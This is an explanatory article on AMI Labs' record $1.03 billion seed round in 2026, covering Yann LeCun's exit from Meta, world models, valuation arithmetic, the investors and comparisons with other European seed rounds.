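# AMI Labs' $1.03 billion seed round, Europe's largest when it closed

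## What is AMI Labs, and what is a seed round?

On 10 March 2026, Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris artificial intelligence company usually known as AMI Labs, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. It had twelve employees and no product. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and this one was Europe's largest at the time. Ineffable Intelligence of London broke the record on 27 April with a $1.1 billion round, Muvija M reported for Reuters.

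Reports differ on the company's age. DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*, a syndicated New York Times story, says it was a month old. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) says it was "not yet three months" old, which fits a founding in mid-December 2025.

### Yann LeCun and the break with Meta

The best-known founder is Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who was 65 when the round closed. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s, he developed the convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise images by passing small filters across them. Phone cameras, medical scans and driver-assistance systems still use these networks, as Dina notes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on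 deep learning. This method trains networks with many layers, and nearly all of today's AI is based on it.

Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to found its research laboratory, FAIR. He was the laboratory's founding director for five years and Meta's chief AI scientist for seven, according to VCPost (2025). On 19 November 2025 he wrote on Facebook that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company.

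The announcement followed a bad few months for FAIR. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had recruited Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and had placed LeCun under Wang's supervision, according to AFP's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) adds that Meta had invested $15 billion in Scale AI, given the new unit its own chief scientist, and cut 600 jobs there, including those of some senior FAIR directors.

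It is hard to tell from outside how much of LeCun's departure was due to principle and how much to office politics. He had not said publicly whether the upheaval played a part, though SiliconANGLE cites a Bloomberg report that he had "clashed with others internally". His scientific disagreement with the industry certainly predates the reorganisation. Both explanations could be true, since Meta was by then spending heavily on the technology that he thought would lead nowhere.

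That technology is the large language model (LLM), an AI model trained mainly to predict text and the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LeCun grants that LLMs are useful and good with sequences of symbols. But in a lecture covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that almost none of the current "agentic" systems, which act on a user's behalf, can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this makes them bad at choosing actions and possibly dangerous. He also told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

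Most of the industry's money backs the opposing view, as LeCun points out. He told the Brown audience that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence. He doesn't promise quick results from the alternative, saying that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

LeCun left Meta but said it would be a partner of his new company. He also said that many of AMI's applications would fall outside Meta's commercial interests, which is a reason to build the company elsewhere. By March 2026 he was discussing the use of AMI's technology in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to Paul and Rooprai (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises US$1.03 billion*. Meta was not among the investors AMI named that month.

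### The founding team

LeCun is executive chairman and remains a professor at New York University, while others run the company day to day. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), the press release for the round, lists the founders' roles, and French Tech Journal has short biographies of most of them.

- Alexandre LeBrun, chief executive, has founded three earlier companies: VirtuOz, which he sold in 2012; Wit.ai, which Meta bought in 2015; and Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' consultations.
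- Laurent Solly, chief operating officer, spent twelve years at Meta, where he became vice-president for Europe, after running the advertising arm of the French broadcaster TF1.
- Saining Xie, chief science officer, studies how networks can learn compact descriptions of images; he teaches at New York University and has worked at both FAIR and Google DeepMind.
- Pascale Fung, chief research and innovation officer, was a senior director at FAIR and holds a chair at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.
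- Michael Rabbat, vice-president of world models, is a researcher in that field and has spoken for the company about its Montreal office, in a profile by Montréal International.

The company's website now also lists Min Lin with the founding team. LeBrun, Solly, Xie and Fung had all worked at Meta, and several of the team already knew each other's work. The start-up was only weeks old, but LeCun described it as the continuation of a research programme he had pursued for several years with colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere.

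### What a world model is

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an agent's actions. A machine can use it to plan by predicting the results of actions before taking them. For example, a robot that has to clear a table can try out several sequences of movements inside the model, compare each predicted result with an empty table, and carry out the sequence that comes closest. Deciding what to predict is difficult because much of what a camera records, such as the glint of a lamp on a glass, is impossible to forecast and irrelevant to the task. AMI Labs therefore wants its models to learn an abstract description of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and to predict how that description changes instead of generating the next image pixel by pixel. LeCun's design for doing this is called JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive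 Architecture.

LeBrun told the New York Times that AMI would operate a lot like a research lab, trying new and untested ideas, and would eventually move into applications from health care to robots. The first customers LeCun has in mind are organisations that run complicated physical systems, such as manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace companies and pharmaceutical groups.

### How a venture round works

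A company with no revenue can rarely borrow much, so it funds its work by selling new shares to investors, who then own part of the company. Start-ups do this in rounds, often a year or two apart, and hope for a higher share price each time because they have more to show, first a prototype, then some customers, then growing sales. Series A follows the seed round, then Series B and so on through the alphabet. Carta's *State of Private Markets*, a regular survey by a company that keeps share registers for start-ups, tracks rounds up to "Series E+".

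No law defines the names of funding rounds, such as "seed", so the company chooses one or a database assigns it. AMI's launch notice and press release say only "round", but LeCun called it a seed. Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* quotes him calling it "one of the largest seeds ever, probably the largest for a European company". The label fits in one respect, since this was the first funding that AMI had disclosed. It doesn't affect shareholders' rights, but the round holds the European record only if it counts as a seed.

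AMI's round was far larger than an ordinary seed round. The median American seed round in the first quarter of 2026 was $3.0 million, according to *Q1 2026 Startup Fundraising Benchmarks* on the blog of Peony, a software vendor, which cites J.P. Morgan and reports that data from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association confirm the figure. AMI raised more than 340 times as much. Its valuation was also far above the norm, even though valuations of ordinary start-ups were at record highs. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) puts the median company's valuation at $24 million after a seed round in the last quarter of 2025, up from $18 million a year earlier, and at $78.7 million after a Series A. AMI's valuation after its seed round was more than fifty times that Series A figure.

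The lead investor negotiates the price and other terms of the round with the founders, and usually invests one of the larger amounts. The other investors then mostly accept those terms or stay out. A lead often takes a board seat too. Investors who share the role are called co-leads, and AMI had five: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, the investment office of Jeff Bezos.

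### What share of AMI the investors bought

The price that the two sides agree is the pre-money valuation, the value of the company before the new investment. Adding the investment gives the post-money valuation. The stake sold is the investment divided by the post-money figure. For AMI:

- Post-money valuation: $3.5 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion
- Stake sold: $1.03 billion ÷ $4.53 billion = 22.7%

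The founders, employees and any earlier shareholders therefore kept about 77.3% of the company between them. This assumes that the whole sum went into new shares, as is normal. Sacra's investment-research profile, *AMI Labs*, also lists a post-money valuation of about $4.5 billion.

The round valued AMI at $3.5 billion pre-money, according to the press release, and Bloomberg Law likewise describes the valuation as "not including dollars raised". Many headlines left out the word "pre-money". Anyone who took $3.5 billion for the post-money figure would wrongly conclude that investors had bought 29.4% of the company.

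The 22.7% stake sold is ordinary, unlike the round's other numbers. Peony says a company sells roughly 23% in a typical Series A, although its own medians, $20 million raised on a pre-money valuation of $49 million, work out at 29%. This helps to explain how a company with no sales can be valued at $3.5 billion. Founders who want to raise $1 billion without selling more than a quarter of their company need a pre-money valuation of at least $3 billion, whatever the company owns. Smith (2025) reported fundraising talks at roughly $3.5 billion in December, well before the deal, when AMI had yet to launch.

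### What happens if someone buys the company

A shareholder who owns 22.7% of a start-up may receive more or less than 22.7% of the proceeds when it is sold, because some shares are paid before others. Founders and employees generally hold common shares, while venture investors generally insist on preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The most important of these rights in a sale is the liquidation preference, which gives holders their money back before common shareholders receive anything. A "1x" preference returns the original investment, and a 2x preference would return twice that amount.

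This arrangement protects investors, which is easiest to see in a company like AMI, whose main tangible asset the day after the round was their cash. If the founders had wound the company up that week with $1.03 billion in the bank and every share ranked equally, the founders and staff would have received 77.3% of it, about $800 million. A 1x preference would instead return all $1.03 billion to the investors.

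In the common "non-participating" form, investors choose when the company is sold whether to take their money back or convert their preferred shares into common shares and take their percentage of the whole price. A "participating" preference, which is better for investors, gives them their money back first and then their percentage of whatever remains. AMI has not published its terms, so the table below is an illustration. It assumes that the company has no debts and issues no more shares before it is sold.

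| Sale price | Investors' proceeds if all shares rank equally | With a 1x non-participating preference | With a 1x participating preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $10 billion | $2.27 billion | $2.27 billion | $3.07 billion |

If AMI Labs sells for $2 billion, investors with a non-participating preference take back their $1.03 billion, because 22.7% of the price would be worth less than half that. The other shareholders, who own 77.3% of the company, get the remaining $0.97 billion, or 48.5% of the price. At $10 billion, the investors convert to common stock and more than double their money, leaving $7.73 billion for the others, so the preference has no effect. Converting pays more than the preference only above $4.53 billion, the post-money valuation, where 22.7% of the price is exactly $1.03 billion. If the price is below $1.03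 billion, the investors take all of it, leaving nothing for the founders.

With terms like these, the investors could get their money back even if AMI sold for slightly less than a quarter of its post-money valuation, provided that no later investors had the right to be paid first. The same protection makes the $4.53 billion valuation an awkward measure of what AMI was worth. It is the price of a protected share multiplied by the total number of shares, but the founders' and employees' shares would not have that protection.

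## How was the round put together, and who invested?

AMI announced the round less than four months after LeCun said he was leaving Meta. In that time, the planned round grew from about €500 million to €890 million, while the reported valuation hardly changed. Dozens of smaller investors joined the five co-leads, and very few have said how much they invested.

### From November 2025 to March 2026

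LeCun confirmed in the third week of November 2025 that he would leave Meta, and his new company was formed on 15 December. According to the French Tech Journal, an English-language news site that tracks AMI's official filings, it began as PengyouCo SAS, at 51 rue de Seine in Paris, with €10,000 of share capital. An SAS is a simplified joint-stock company, a French legal form that lets founders write many of their own rules on votes and management. PengyouCo became Advanced Machine Intelligence in January 2026.

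The fundraising was public almost as soon as the company existed. That December, the Financial Times reported talks to raise around €500 million at a valuation of nearly €3 billion, according to *La Machine #56*, an issue of the Journal's AI newsletter (O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, 2025). *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) gave the dollar equivalents as about $586 million and roughly $3.5 billion, and added that Meta would not invest. LeCun named LeBrun chief executive on LinkedIn on 18 December. Earlier that month, at the AI-Pulse conference, LeCun had explained the choice of Paris by saying that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized by the current models of generative AI".

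Some individuals invested early. The Journal dates one personal investment by the French entrepreneur Briac Lescure to January. AMI announced the full round on 10 March.

Jones Day's *Advanced Machine Intelligence raises record $1.03 billion financing round* (2026) says that the law firm advised AMI on both its formation and its financing. Gide, a French law firm, says it acted for several of the leading American and European investors and put three teams on the transaction.

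### How old was AMI, and how many people worked there?

AMI was 85 days old on 10 March, counting from its registration, which supports Bloomberg's figure of just under three months. The figure of four months in other reports runs from LeCun's announcement in November, about sixteen weeks before the round. Levinson (2026) calls the company two months old and dates its founding to January, when it took its present name. The New York Times's figure of one month is harder to explain. It may run from February, when LeCun joined as executive chairman according to the Journal's timeline, although Smith had reported in December that he would take that post.

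The best source for the staff of twelve is also the New York Times, which heise online's *World model instead of LLM* credits for the number. Levinson gives the same figure, which works out to about $86 million raised per employee. If the twelve include the six founders named in the press release, AMI had hired only six other people when it announced the round.

The French Tech Journal's online directory, *AMI Labs — Investor & Team Explorer*, lists sixteen team members. This is consistent with the earlier count, since AMI was recruiting in all four of its cities that month and the Journal keeps adding to its lists.

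### Why the round grew while the price stayed put

O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *La Machine #67* that AMI set out to raise €500 million but was "overwhelmed by demand" and doubled its target. The €890 million it raised was 78% more than the original target, somewhat less than double.

The change in valuation between December and March depends on whether the $3.5 billion discussed in December included the new investment, which neither Smith nor the newsletter specifies. The March figure is pre-money, as Gide and Oreskovic (2026) also report. The table shows both readings of the December figure beside the final deal.

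| | Amount raised | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December talks, if $3.5 billion was pre-money | $0.586 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.09 billion | 14.3% |
| December talks, if $3.5 billion was post-money | $0.586 billion | $2.91 billion | $3.5 billion | 16.7% |
| March round | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.53 billion | 22.7% |

On the first reading, the price stayed the same and AMI sold more shares. On the second, the pre-money valuation rose by a fifth between December and March. Either way, the founders gave up a clearly larger part of the company than they had first discussed.

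A company with too many willing investors can raise its price, turn some of them away or sell more shares, and AMI mostly chose to sell more shares. Raising $1.03 billion for only 14.3% of the company would have required a pre-money valuation of about $6.15 billion, and outsiders can't know whether anyone would have paid that.

Selling extra shares at an unchanged price doesn't reduce the paper value of the existing ones, because each new share brings in its own price in cash. If $3.5 billion was the pre-money figure, the shares held by the founders, staff and other early holders would have been worth that much under the smaller plan too. But these holders give up part of any later gain, because they kept about 77.3% of AMI instead of 85.7%. In return, the company got an extra $444 million. Leaving aside later rounds and any liquidation preference, the early holders are better off if that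 money makes AMI at least 11% more valuable in the end than it would otherwise have been.

A laboratory with no revenue can probably meet that test easily. If AMI had raised only $586 million, it would have had to return to investors sooner and sell more shares then. A moderate valuation also makes the next round easier, because new investors will compare their offer with a post-money valuation of $4.53 billion. With a pre-money valuation of $6.15 billion, that figure would have been about $7.2 billion. The founders have not said publicly that they reasoned this way.

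### What the company filings show

French companies must file their articles of association and any capital increase with a public register. These filings can show how many shares a company issued and what rights the articles attach to them. They seldom show the whole deal, because founders and investors usually settle the more sensitive terms in a shareholders' agreement, which stays private.

The French Tech Journal's *AMI*, published on 19 March 2026, draws on several of these documents. It counts at least 67 investors and reports that AMI closed the fundraising in two and a half weeks and filled about 94% of the round. It also reports that the investors got standard protections and the founders kept firm control. Only paying subscribers can read the full breakdown, and the public summary leaves some of these points open.

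The press was reporting talks in December, so the two and a half weeks probably cover only the formal stage, in which investors who have already agreed to the terms sign for their shares and pay. That is still quick for so many parties in so many countries.

The 94% is harder to interpret. The Journal says the shortfall was "most likely for technical reasons". The round attracted more money than the company sought, so a lack of buyers is an unlikely cause. Shareholders usually authorise a maximum number of new shares, and a company may set that maximum higher than it expects to need. Some investors may also have promised money that had not arrived by the filing date.

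The summary doesn't make clear what the 94% is a percentage of. If AMI had authorised $1.03 billion of shares and issued 94% of them, it had sold about $970 million by then, and the investors' stake was 21.7% instead of 22.7%. If the $1.03 billion was the 94% already issued, AMI had authorised about $1.1 billion and the announced sum is correct. Cathay Innovation says in its release that AMI "has raised" $1.03 billion, which fits the second reading better, though companies sometimes announce commitments as money raised.

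"Standard protections" normally include a liquidation preference. They often also include an anti-dilution clause, which compensates investors if the company later sells shares at a lower price, and a right to veto a few major decisions, such as a sale of the company. The Journal's public summary doesn't list AMI's protections, so the size of any preference and whether it is participating remain undisclosed.

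### How the founders kept control

The clearest evidence on control comes from December, well before the announcement. According to the Journal's timeline, the company then had one million shares, which revised articles of association divided into ordinary shares and "SP preference shares" with ten times the voting rights. In French company law, a preference share is any share with special rights, in this case extra votes. These shares differ from the preferred shares that venture investors buy to get their money back first.

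Each SP share carries ten votes and each ordinary share carries one. If 10 of every 100 shares are SP shares, they carry 100 votes and the other 90 shares carry 90, so the owners of a tenth of the company can outvote everyone else. The exact threshold is one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. Founders with this arrangement can sell most of their company over several rounds and still choose who runs it.

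The timeline doesn't show how many of the million shares were SP shares or who held them, although the founders are the most likely holders because the company was only a few weeks old. With 22.7% of the company, the investors would have 2.9% of the votes if every earlier share carried ten votes and 22.7% if none did, far from a majority in either case.

Votes are only part of control, because an investor with a veto can block a decision however small its stake. Investors also have at least one seat on the board, as the Journal's directory lists Dana Settle, co-founder and managing partner of Greycroft, as a member. The Journal's subheading describes AMI as "retaining full control", while the summary beneath it uses the phrase "strong founder control". The second description is safer, because an investor sits on the board and the shareholders' agreement is unpublished.

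By the same figures, the founders paid one cent per share (€10,000 of capital divided among a million shares). At a pre-money valuation of about €3 billion, each share would be worth around €3,000, assuming AMI had issued no others in the meantime.

### Who invested

AMI's press release names 26 investors, including the co-leads. The Journal has found many more, mostly through the investors' own announcements. Its directory lists 71 investors, made up of 11 companies and institutions, 22 venture firms and 38 business angels (individuals investing their own money). A later update from the Journal puts the total at 89, although its three categories add up to 87.

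Such totals are approximate because the directory counts Jeff Bezos both as an individual and through Bezos Expeditions, and lists several fund partners alongside their own funds. This table groups the better-known investors by type and region.

| Kind of investor | Europe | United States | Asia and the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-leads | Cathay Innovation, Hiro Capital, HV Capital | Greycroft, Bezos Expeditions | |
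| Strategic investors | Publicis, Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault, ZEBOX Ventures | Nvidia | Samsung, Toyota Ventures (also in the US), Sea |
| Family money | Association Familiale Mulliez, Artémis, Aglaé | | |
| State-linked investors | Bpifrance Digital Venture | | Temasek |
| Other venture firms | Eurazeo, daphni, Serena, C4 Ventures, firstminute capital | Obvious Ventures, Eval Ventures | SBVA, Shorooq |
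| Individuals | Xavier Niel, Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee | Jeff Bezos, Eric Schmidt, Mark Cuban, Jim Breyer, Mark Leslie | |

The directory places more than half of the round's 71 listed investors in France, including about two-thirds of the angels. The lead investors were more mixed, with three European firms and two American investors. Six of the seven investors named later in the Journal's update are based in the United States, including four funds in the San Francisco area and two individuals.

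### The five co-leads

Cathay Innovation, a Paris venture firm affiliated with Cathay Capital, has given the fullest explanation of why it invested. It manages more than €2.5 billion and had backed LeBrun's previous company, Nabla, from its early days. Its chief executive, Denis Barrier, is the only investor with a statement in the press release. He says the first discussion of AMI "wasn't a pitch" but a talk between partners who already trusted each other. He also calls world models a "fundamental shift" that would let AI work in the physical world, and approves of the company's European roots and worldwide offices.

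Barrier mentions LeBrun's record of building companies before the science, although most of the press coverage was about LeCun. Cathay also has a stake in Nabla, AMI's first partner, so it stands to gain from both investments if the partnership works. Its stake in Nabla gave it better information than most investors had, but also makes it a less impartial judge.

Greycroft, a New York firm with roughly $2 billion under management, got the board seat. Hiro Capital, of London and Luxembourg, specialises in robotics, gaming, defence and what it calls physical AI, so a company building world models is close to what it usually funds. One of its general partners is Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, who later worked at Meta. HV Capital is a general venture investor from Munich. Bezos Expeditions has no outside clients, so it can more easily accept a long wait for results.

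None of the five lead investors is a Silicon Valley venture firm. That is consistent with LeCun's complaint about the Valley, but it doesn't show whether the big Californian firms declined, lost out or never received an offer.

Even firms of this size would have struggled to fund the round alone. If the five had split it equally, each would have invested about €178 million, or some 7% of everything Cathay manages. That is an unusual risk for a venture firm to take on one company with no product, so it makes sense to share the round among many investors.

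### Companies, families and states

The strategic investors come from industries that might one day use AMI's models or supply the company. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use to train their systems. Samsung makes electronics, Toyota Ventures is the investment arm of a carmaker, and the Dassault group works in aviation and defence. ZEBOX Ventures belongs to the shipping company CMA CGM. Publicis, an advertising group, has the least obvious connection to machines that understand the physical world.

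None of these companies gives a reason for investing in AMI's press release. The Journal suggests that AI for physical reasoning fits Toyota's interest in cars and robots, which is plausible but is the Journal's interpretation. AMI has not disclosed whether any strategic investor received early access to its technology or agreed to supply the company. The release lists Nvidia and Toyota Ventures in the main group below the co-leads, but places Samsung, prominent in many headlines, further down under "additional significant participation".

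Min Lin, who runs AMI's Singapore office, was previously a principal research scientist at Sea, the Singapore group behind the shopping platform Shopee.

Several of France's richest business families invested. Association Familiale Mulliez represents the owners of the Auchan supermarkets and Decathlon sports shops. Artémis is the holding company of the Pinault family, which controls the luxury group Kering, and Aglaé has ties to Kering's rival LVMH. The telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel invested as an individual. Investors like these can usually wait longer for returns than a venture fund, which has to return money to its own backers after a fixed number of years. The press release's description of AMI's backers as "long-term" therefore seems fair for this group.

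State investors also took part, though as minor names on the list. Bpifrance is France's public investment bank, and Temasek is Singapore's state investment company. AMI has offices in both countries. The release includes no statement from either investor about what it hoped to gain. Gulf money came in less directly, through Shorooq, an Abu Dhabi venture firm whose participation SceneNow's *Shorooq Backs $1B Startup AMI Labs* (2026) reported. According to the Journal, Shorooq's backers include the sovereign wealth funds Mubadala and ADQ of Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. AMI also has an office in Montreal, but the Journal's directory lists no investor as based in Canada.

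### Smaller funds and individuals

The smaller venture firms explained their investments more readily, and their reasons resemble LeCun's own argument. C4 Ventures, a European firm, contrasted AMI with the many companies that "focus on bigger language models". SBVA (2026), a Seoul firm formerly known as SoftBank Ventures Asia, presented its investment as a way to "pioneer the era of world models". Press releases are weak evidence of why firms invest, because investors want to be seen backing a big idea.

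Personal ties probably mattered as much. Julien Codorniou, a partner at the venture firm 20VC, met LeBrun about twenty years ago and had invested in Nabla at its earliest stage. The French firm Serena came to AMI through LeCun's LinkedIn posts about open-source software. Two of AMI's founders, LeCun and Fung, advise Alpha Intelligence Capital, a fund that bought shares in the company. Such overlaps are common in venture capital, and nothing suggests that the fund got special terms, but its investment is weaker evidence of AMI's merits than an unconnected investor's would be.

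SBVA is one of the few investors to have published how much it put in. It committed €30 million from three of its funds, one of them newly created. That was 3.4% of the round and bought a little under 0.8% of AMI. SBVA's investment was more than twice the average of about €13 million across the 67 investors the Journal counted in March.

Many of the others must have invested far less. Resonance, a French firm on the list, runs a €50 million fund. One of the angels, Maxime Verschoor, works for a firm that normally invests €100,000 to €200,000 in very young companies. Thirty cheques of €200,000 would come to €6 million, less than 1% of the round. AMI let many French angels invest, but most of the €890 million must have come from a much smaller group of institutions and very rich people. Of their shares, only SBVA's is public.

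## Was it Europe's largest seed round, and for how long?

AMI's round was the largest seed round any European company had announced, and it held the record for 48 days. Databases define seed rounds differently, but AMI's also ranks first under two other definitions, though only narrowly under one of them.

### Who claimed the record

LeCun said the round was "probably" the largest seed for a European company, but the press mostly dropped the qualifier. Tech.eu stated the record as fact while also quoting his qualified statement. The Financial Times used "Europe's largest seed round" in its headline, which ottomengis reproduces in *Yann LeCun's AI Startup AMI Labs Raises Over $1 Billion*. Of the three, only Crunchbase News, in a story that CryptoRank carries, gave a basis for the claim, which was Crunchbase's own database of funding rounds.

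Omitting "probably" did little harm. The previous record was at most $220 million, so only an overlooked round more than four times that size could have disproved the claim.

A few reports wrongly suggested that the round was the largest in the world. The Next Web's *Europe’s top 10 funding rounds this week* (2026) called it the largest by a European company "and quite possibly anywhere". The headline of Startups Magazine's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises largest-ever seed round* doesn't limit the claim to Europe, although the article does. The American company Thinking Machines Lab held the world record, having raised about $2 billion in a seed round in 2025, nearly twice as much as AMI.

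### What the databases count as a seed round

PitchBook, an American company that sells data on private investments, mostly accepts the label that the parties to a deal use. Its reports on the United States count a round as a seed if the investors or the press release call it one, or if it is a company's first round and smaller than $500,000. PitchBook's *Introducing the Pre-Seed Dataset* (2023) describes a similar approach to "pre-seed" rounds, which come before seed rounds. Outside the United States and Europe, a round counts as pre-seed if a news story or press release uses the term.

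AMI's round was about two thousand times the $500,000 limit, so under this method it could count as a seed round only if it was called one. The press release doesn't use the word "seed", so the label probably comes from LeCun's own announcement and the news stories that repeated it.

PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) lists AMI as a seed deal of €883.3 million that closed on 19 March. The small difference from the usual figure of €890 million probably comes from the exchange rate. The report's categories aren't entirely consistent, since one table lists the German company NEURA Robotics' deal under "late-stage VC" and another lists it under "venture growth".

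Without the seed label, AMI's round would most likely have counted as "early-stage" investment, the next category up. *Venture capital investment received by firms headquartered in the United States*, a chart from the American government statistics agency NCSES based on PitchBook data, limits that category to companies less than five years old. If the round has a letter, it must be Series A or B. AMI was well under the age limit.

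Crunchbase also relies on reported labels. Its seed totals include seed, pre-seed and angel rounds of any size, but include venture rounds with no stated series only if they are $3 million or less. Crunchbase notes that some heavily funded companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, never had a reported seed round. These companies are missing from any ranking of seed rounds, however much they raised at the start.

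Dealroom, a database company in Amsterdam, often sorts rounds by size in its charts instead. It counts rounds of about $1 million to $4 million as seeds, and anything above $100 million as a "mega round". On that scale, neither AMI's round nor any other that has held the European record is a seed, and the largest seed round in Europe would always be about $4 million.

If LeCun had called the same deal a Series A, the previous holder would have kept the seed record until late April. The label also affects funding statistics. European technology companies raised just over €2.4 billion in seed funding in 2025, according to Tech.eu (2026), and AMI's €890 million equals more than a third of that. Comparisons of European seed funding in 2025 and 2026 should therefore exclude AMI, so that one company's round isn't mistaken for a general increase.

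PitchBook reported in May 2026 that investors who specialise in young companies see seed rounds of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars as a problem, and as potentially harmful to start-ups.

### Does the record hold under other definitions?

If European companies are compared by the size of their first outside funding round, whatever they called it, AMI still ranks first among the obvious candidates, but narrowly. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company in London, raised $600 million in its first external round in 2025. Kraken Technologies, a British energy-software business, came much closer with its first round separate from its parent company, Octopus Energy. Rajan and Allaway put that deal at €853.1 million and date it to January 2026, which leaves AMI ahead by about €30 million, or 3.5%.

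Kraken is an odd comparison, because it already had a large business and PitchBook classes its round as late-stage. This definition removes the arbitrary label, but its weakness is that it groups a new laboratory with an established company whose parent has just decided to sell some shares.

Taken literally, the definition might exclude AMI. If Briac Lescure's January investment was separate, the $1.03 billion was not AMI's first outside money. The same problem applies to the company that later broke AMI's record, because a small venture firm was its first investor. It makes more sense to ignore these earlier investments and compare the first substantial rounds.

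The other definition counts equity, the money investors pay for shares, but not loans. Companies often announce the two as a single figure. Cloover, a German company in clean energy and finance, raised €1.04 billion in January 2026, more than AMI, and PitchBook classes the deal as early-stage. But Rajan and Allaway point out that only €22 million was equity and the rest was debt. A lender expects repayment with interest and usually has some claim on the borrower's assets or income, so a loan of that size is weak evidence of what investors think a young company is worth.

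AMI easily passes the equity test. Nothing published suggests that its total included loans, and its equity round was about forty times the size of Cloover's. The test matters much more for the previous record holder.

### The earlier records

Lists of European seed records usually begin with Mistral AI, a Paris developer of large language models, which raised €105 million in June 2023. Fortune (2024) gives the sum as $113 million. H Company, also in Paris, raised $220 million in May 2024.

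| Company | Date | Amount | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, Paris | June 2023 | $113 million (€105 million) | |
| H Company, Paris | May 2024 | $220 million | 1.9 |
| AMI Labs, Paris | 10 March 2026 | $1.03 billion (€890 million) | 4.7 |
| Ineffable Intelligence, London | 27 April 2026 | $1.1 billion (£814 million) | 1.07 |

The increase from H's round to AMI's is by far the largest, and it may be even larger than the table suggests. *La Machine #2* (O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, 2024) reproduces a list from the research firm CB Insights that splits H's $220 million into a $100 million seed round on 29 April, whose investors included Accel, Amazon and the French fund Aglaé, and a $120 million convertible note on 8 May.

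A convertible note is a loan that normally turns into shares when the company next sells stock, often at a lower price than new investors pay. Founders like notes because they can take the money without first agreeing on a valuation. Until the note converts, its holder is a lender and not a shareholder. H could reasonably add the two sums together because it could spend all $220 million, but less than half of that money had bought shares.

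If only the $100 million counts, H never held the record, because Mistral had already raised $113 million. AMI's round was about nine times the size of Mistral's and ten times the size of H's. On either count, AMI beat the previous record by a wide margin.

It is less certain that H held the record until AMI's round. No widely reported European seed round in those 22 months exceeded $220 million, but it may be unclear whether to count a company that split its funding or had headquarters on two continents. If another company did hold the record in between, AMI beat the previous record by somewhat less, but its round was still the largest when it closed.

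### How Ineffable Intelligence took the record

Ineffable Intelligence announced its $1.1 billion round on 27 April 2026. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion and names Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners as lead investors. Like AMI, Ineffable is a laboratory whose main attraction is a famous scientist.

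That scientist is David Silver, a professor at University College London who led the reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward its trainers have defined. Silver worked on AlphaGo, which used the technique to beat leading professionals at the board game Go. He now wants to build a "superlearner" that would learn everything from basic movement to new scientific ideas through its own experience, without relying on human-produced data. LeCun plans to use a different method, but both men are betting that human writing is too narrow a source for machines to learn from.

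The company was a little older than AMI when it announced its round. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) cites British company records showing that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up the company in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, had approached him as early as 2024, hoping to back any company he started. Flying Fish was the first investor and also took part in the seed round. By September Gorham had joined Ineffable as one of six new "cofounders", four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

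The other investors included Nvidia, Google, Index Ventures, DST Global and the Swedish firm EQT, according to UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round*. Nvidia backed both record holders within seven weeks. Quartz cites a report that Nvidia's venture arm put at least $250 million into Ineffable. That minimum would be 23% of the round and about 5% of the company.

Britain's government also invested, through its new Sovereign AI unit and the state-owned British Business Bank. Muvija M reported that the bank put in $20 million. That is less than 2% of the round and bought about 0.4% of the company. Neither that report nor UKTN's gives a figure for Sovereign AI's investment. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, presented the deal as support for a British company at the frontier of AI, but private investors supplied nearly all the money unless Sovereign AI's investment was very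 large.

Unlike AMI's co-leads, Sequoia and Lightspeed are Silicon Valley venture firms, and two of the best known. UKTN's list of backers is also much shorter than AMI's, with only ten investors besides the two public bodies.

On price, the two deals were closer than the headlines suggest. Most reports value AMI at $3.5 billion and Ineffable at $5.1 billion, a gap of 46%, but the first figure is pre-money and the second is post-money. On the same basis the gap is much smaller:

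- **Pre-money valuation:** $3.5 billion for AMI and $4 billion for Ineffable.
- **Post-money valuation:** $4.53 billion for AMI and $5.1 billion for Ineffable.
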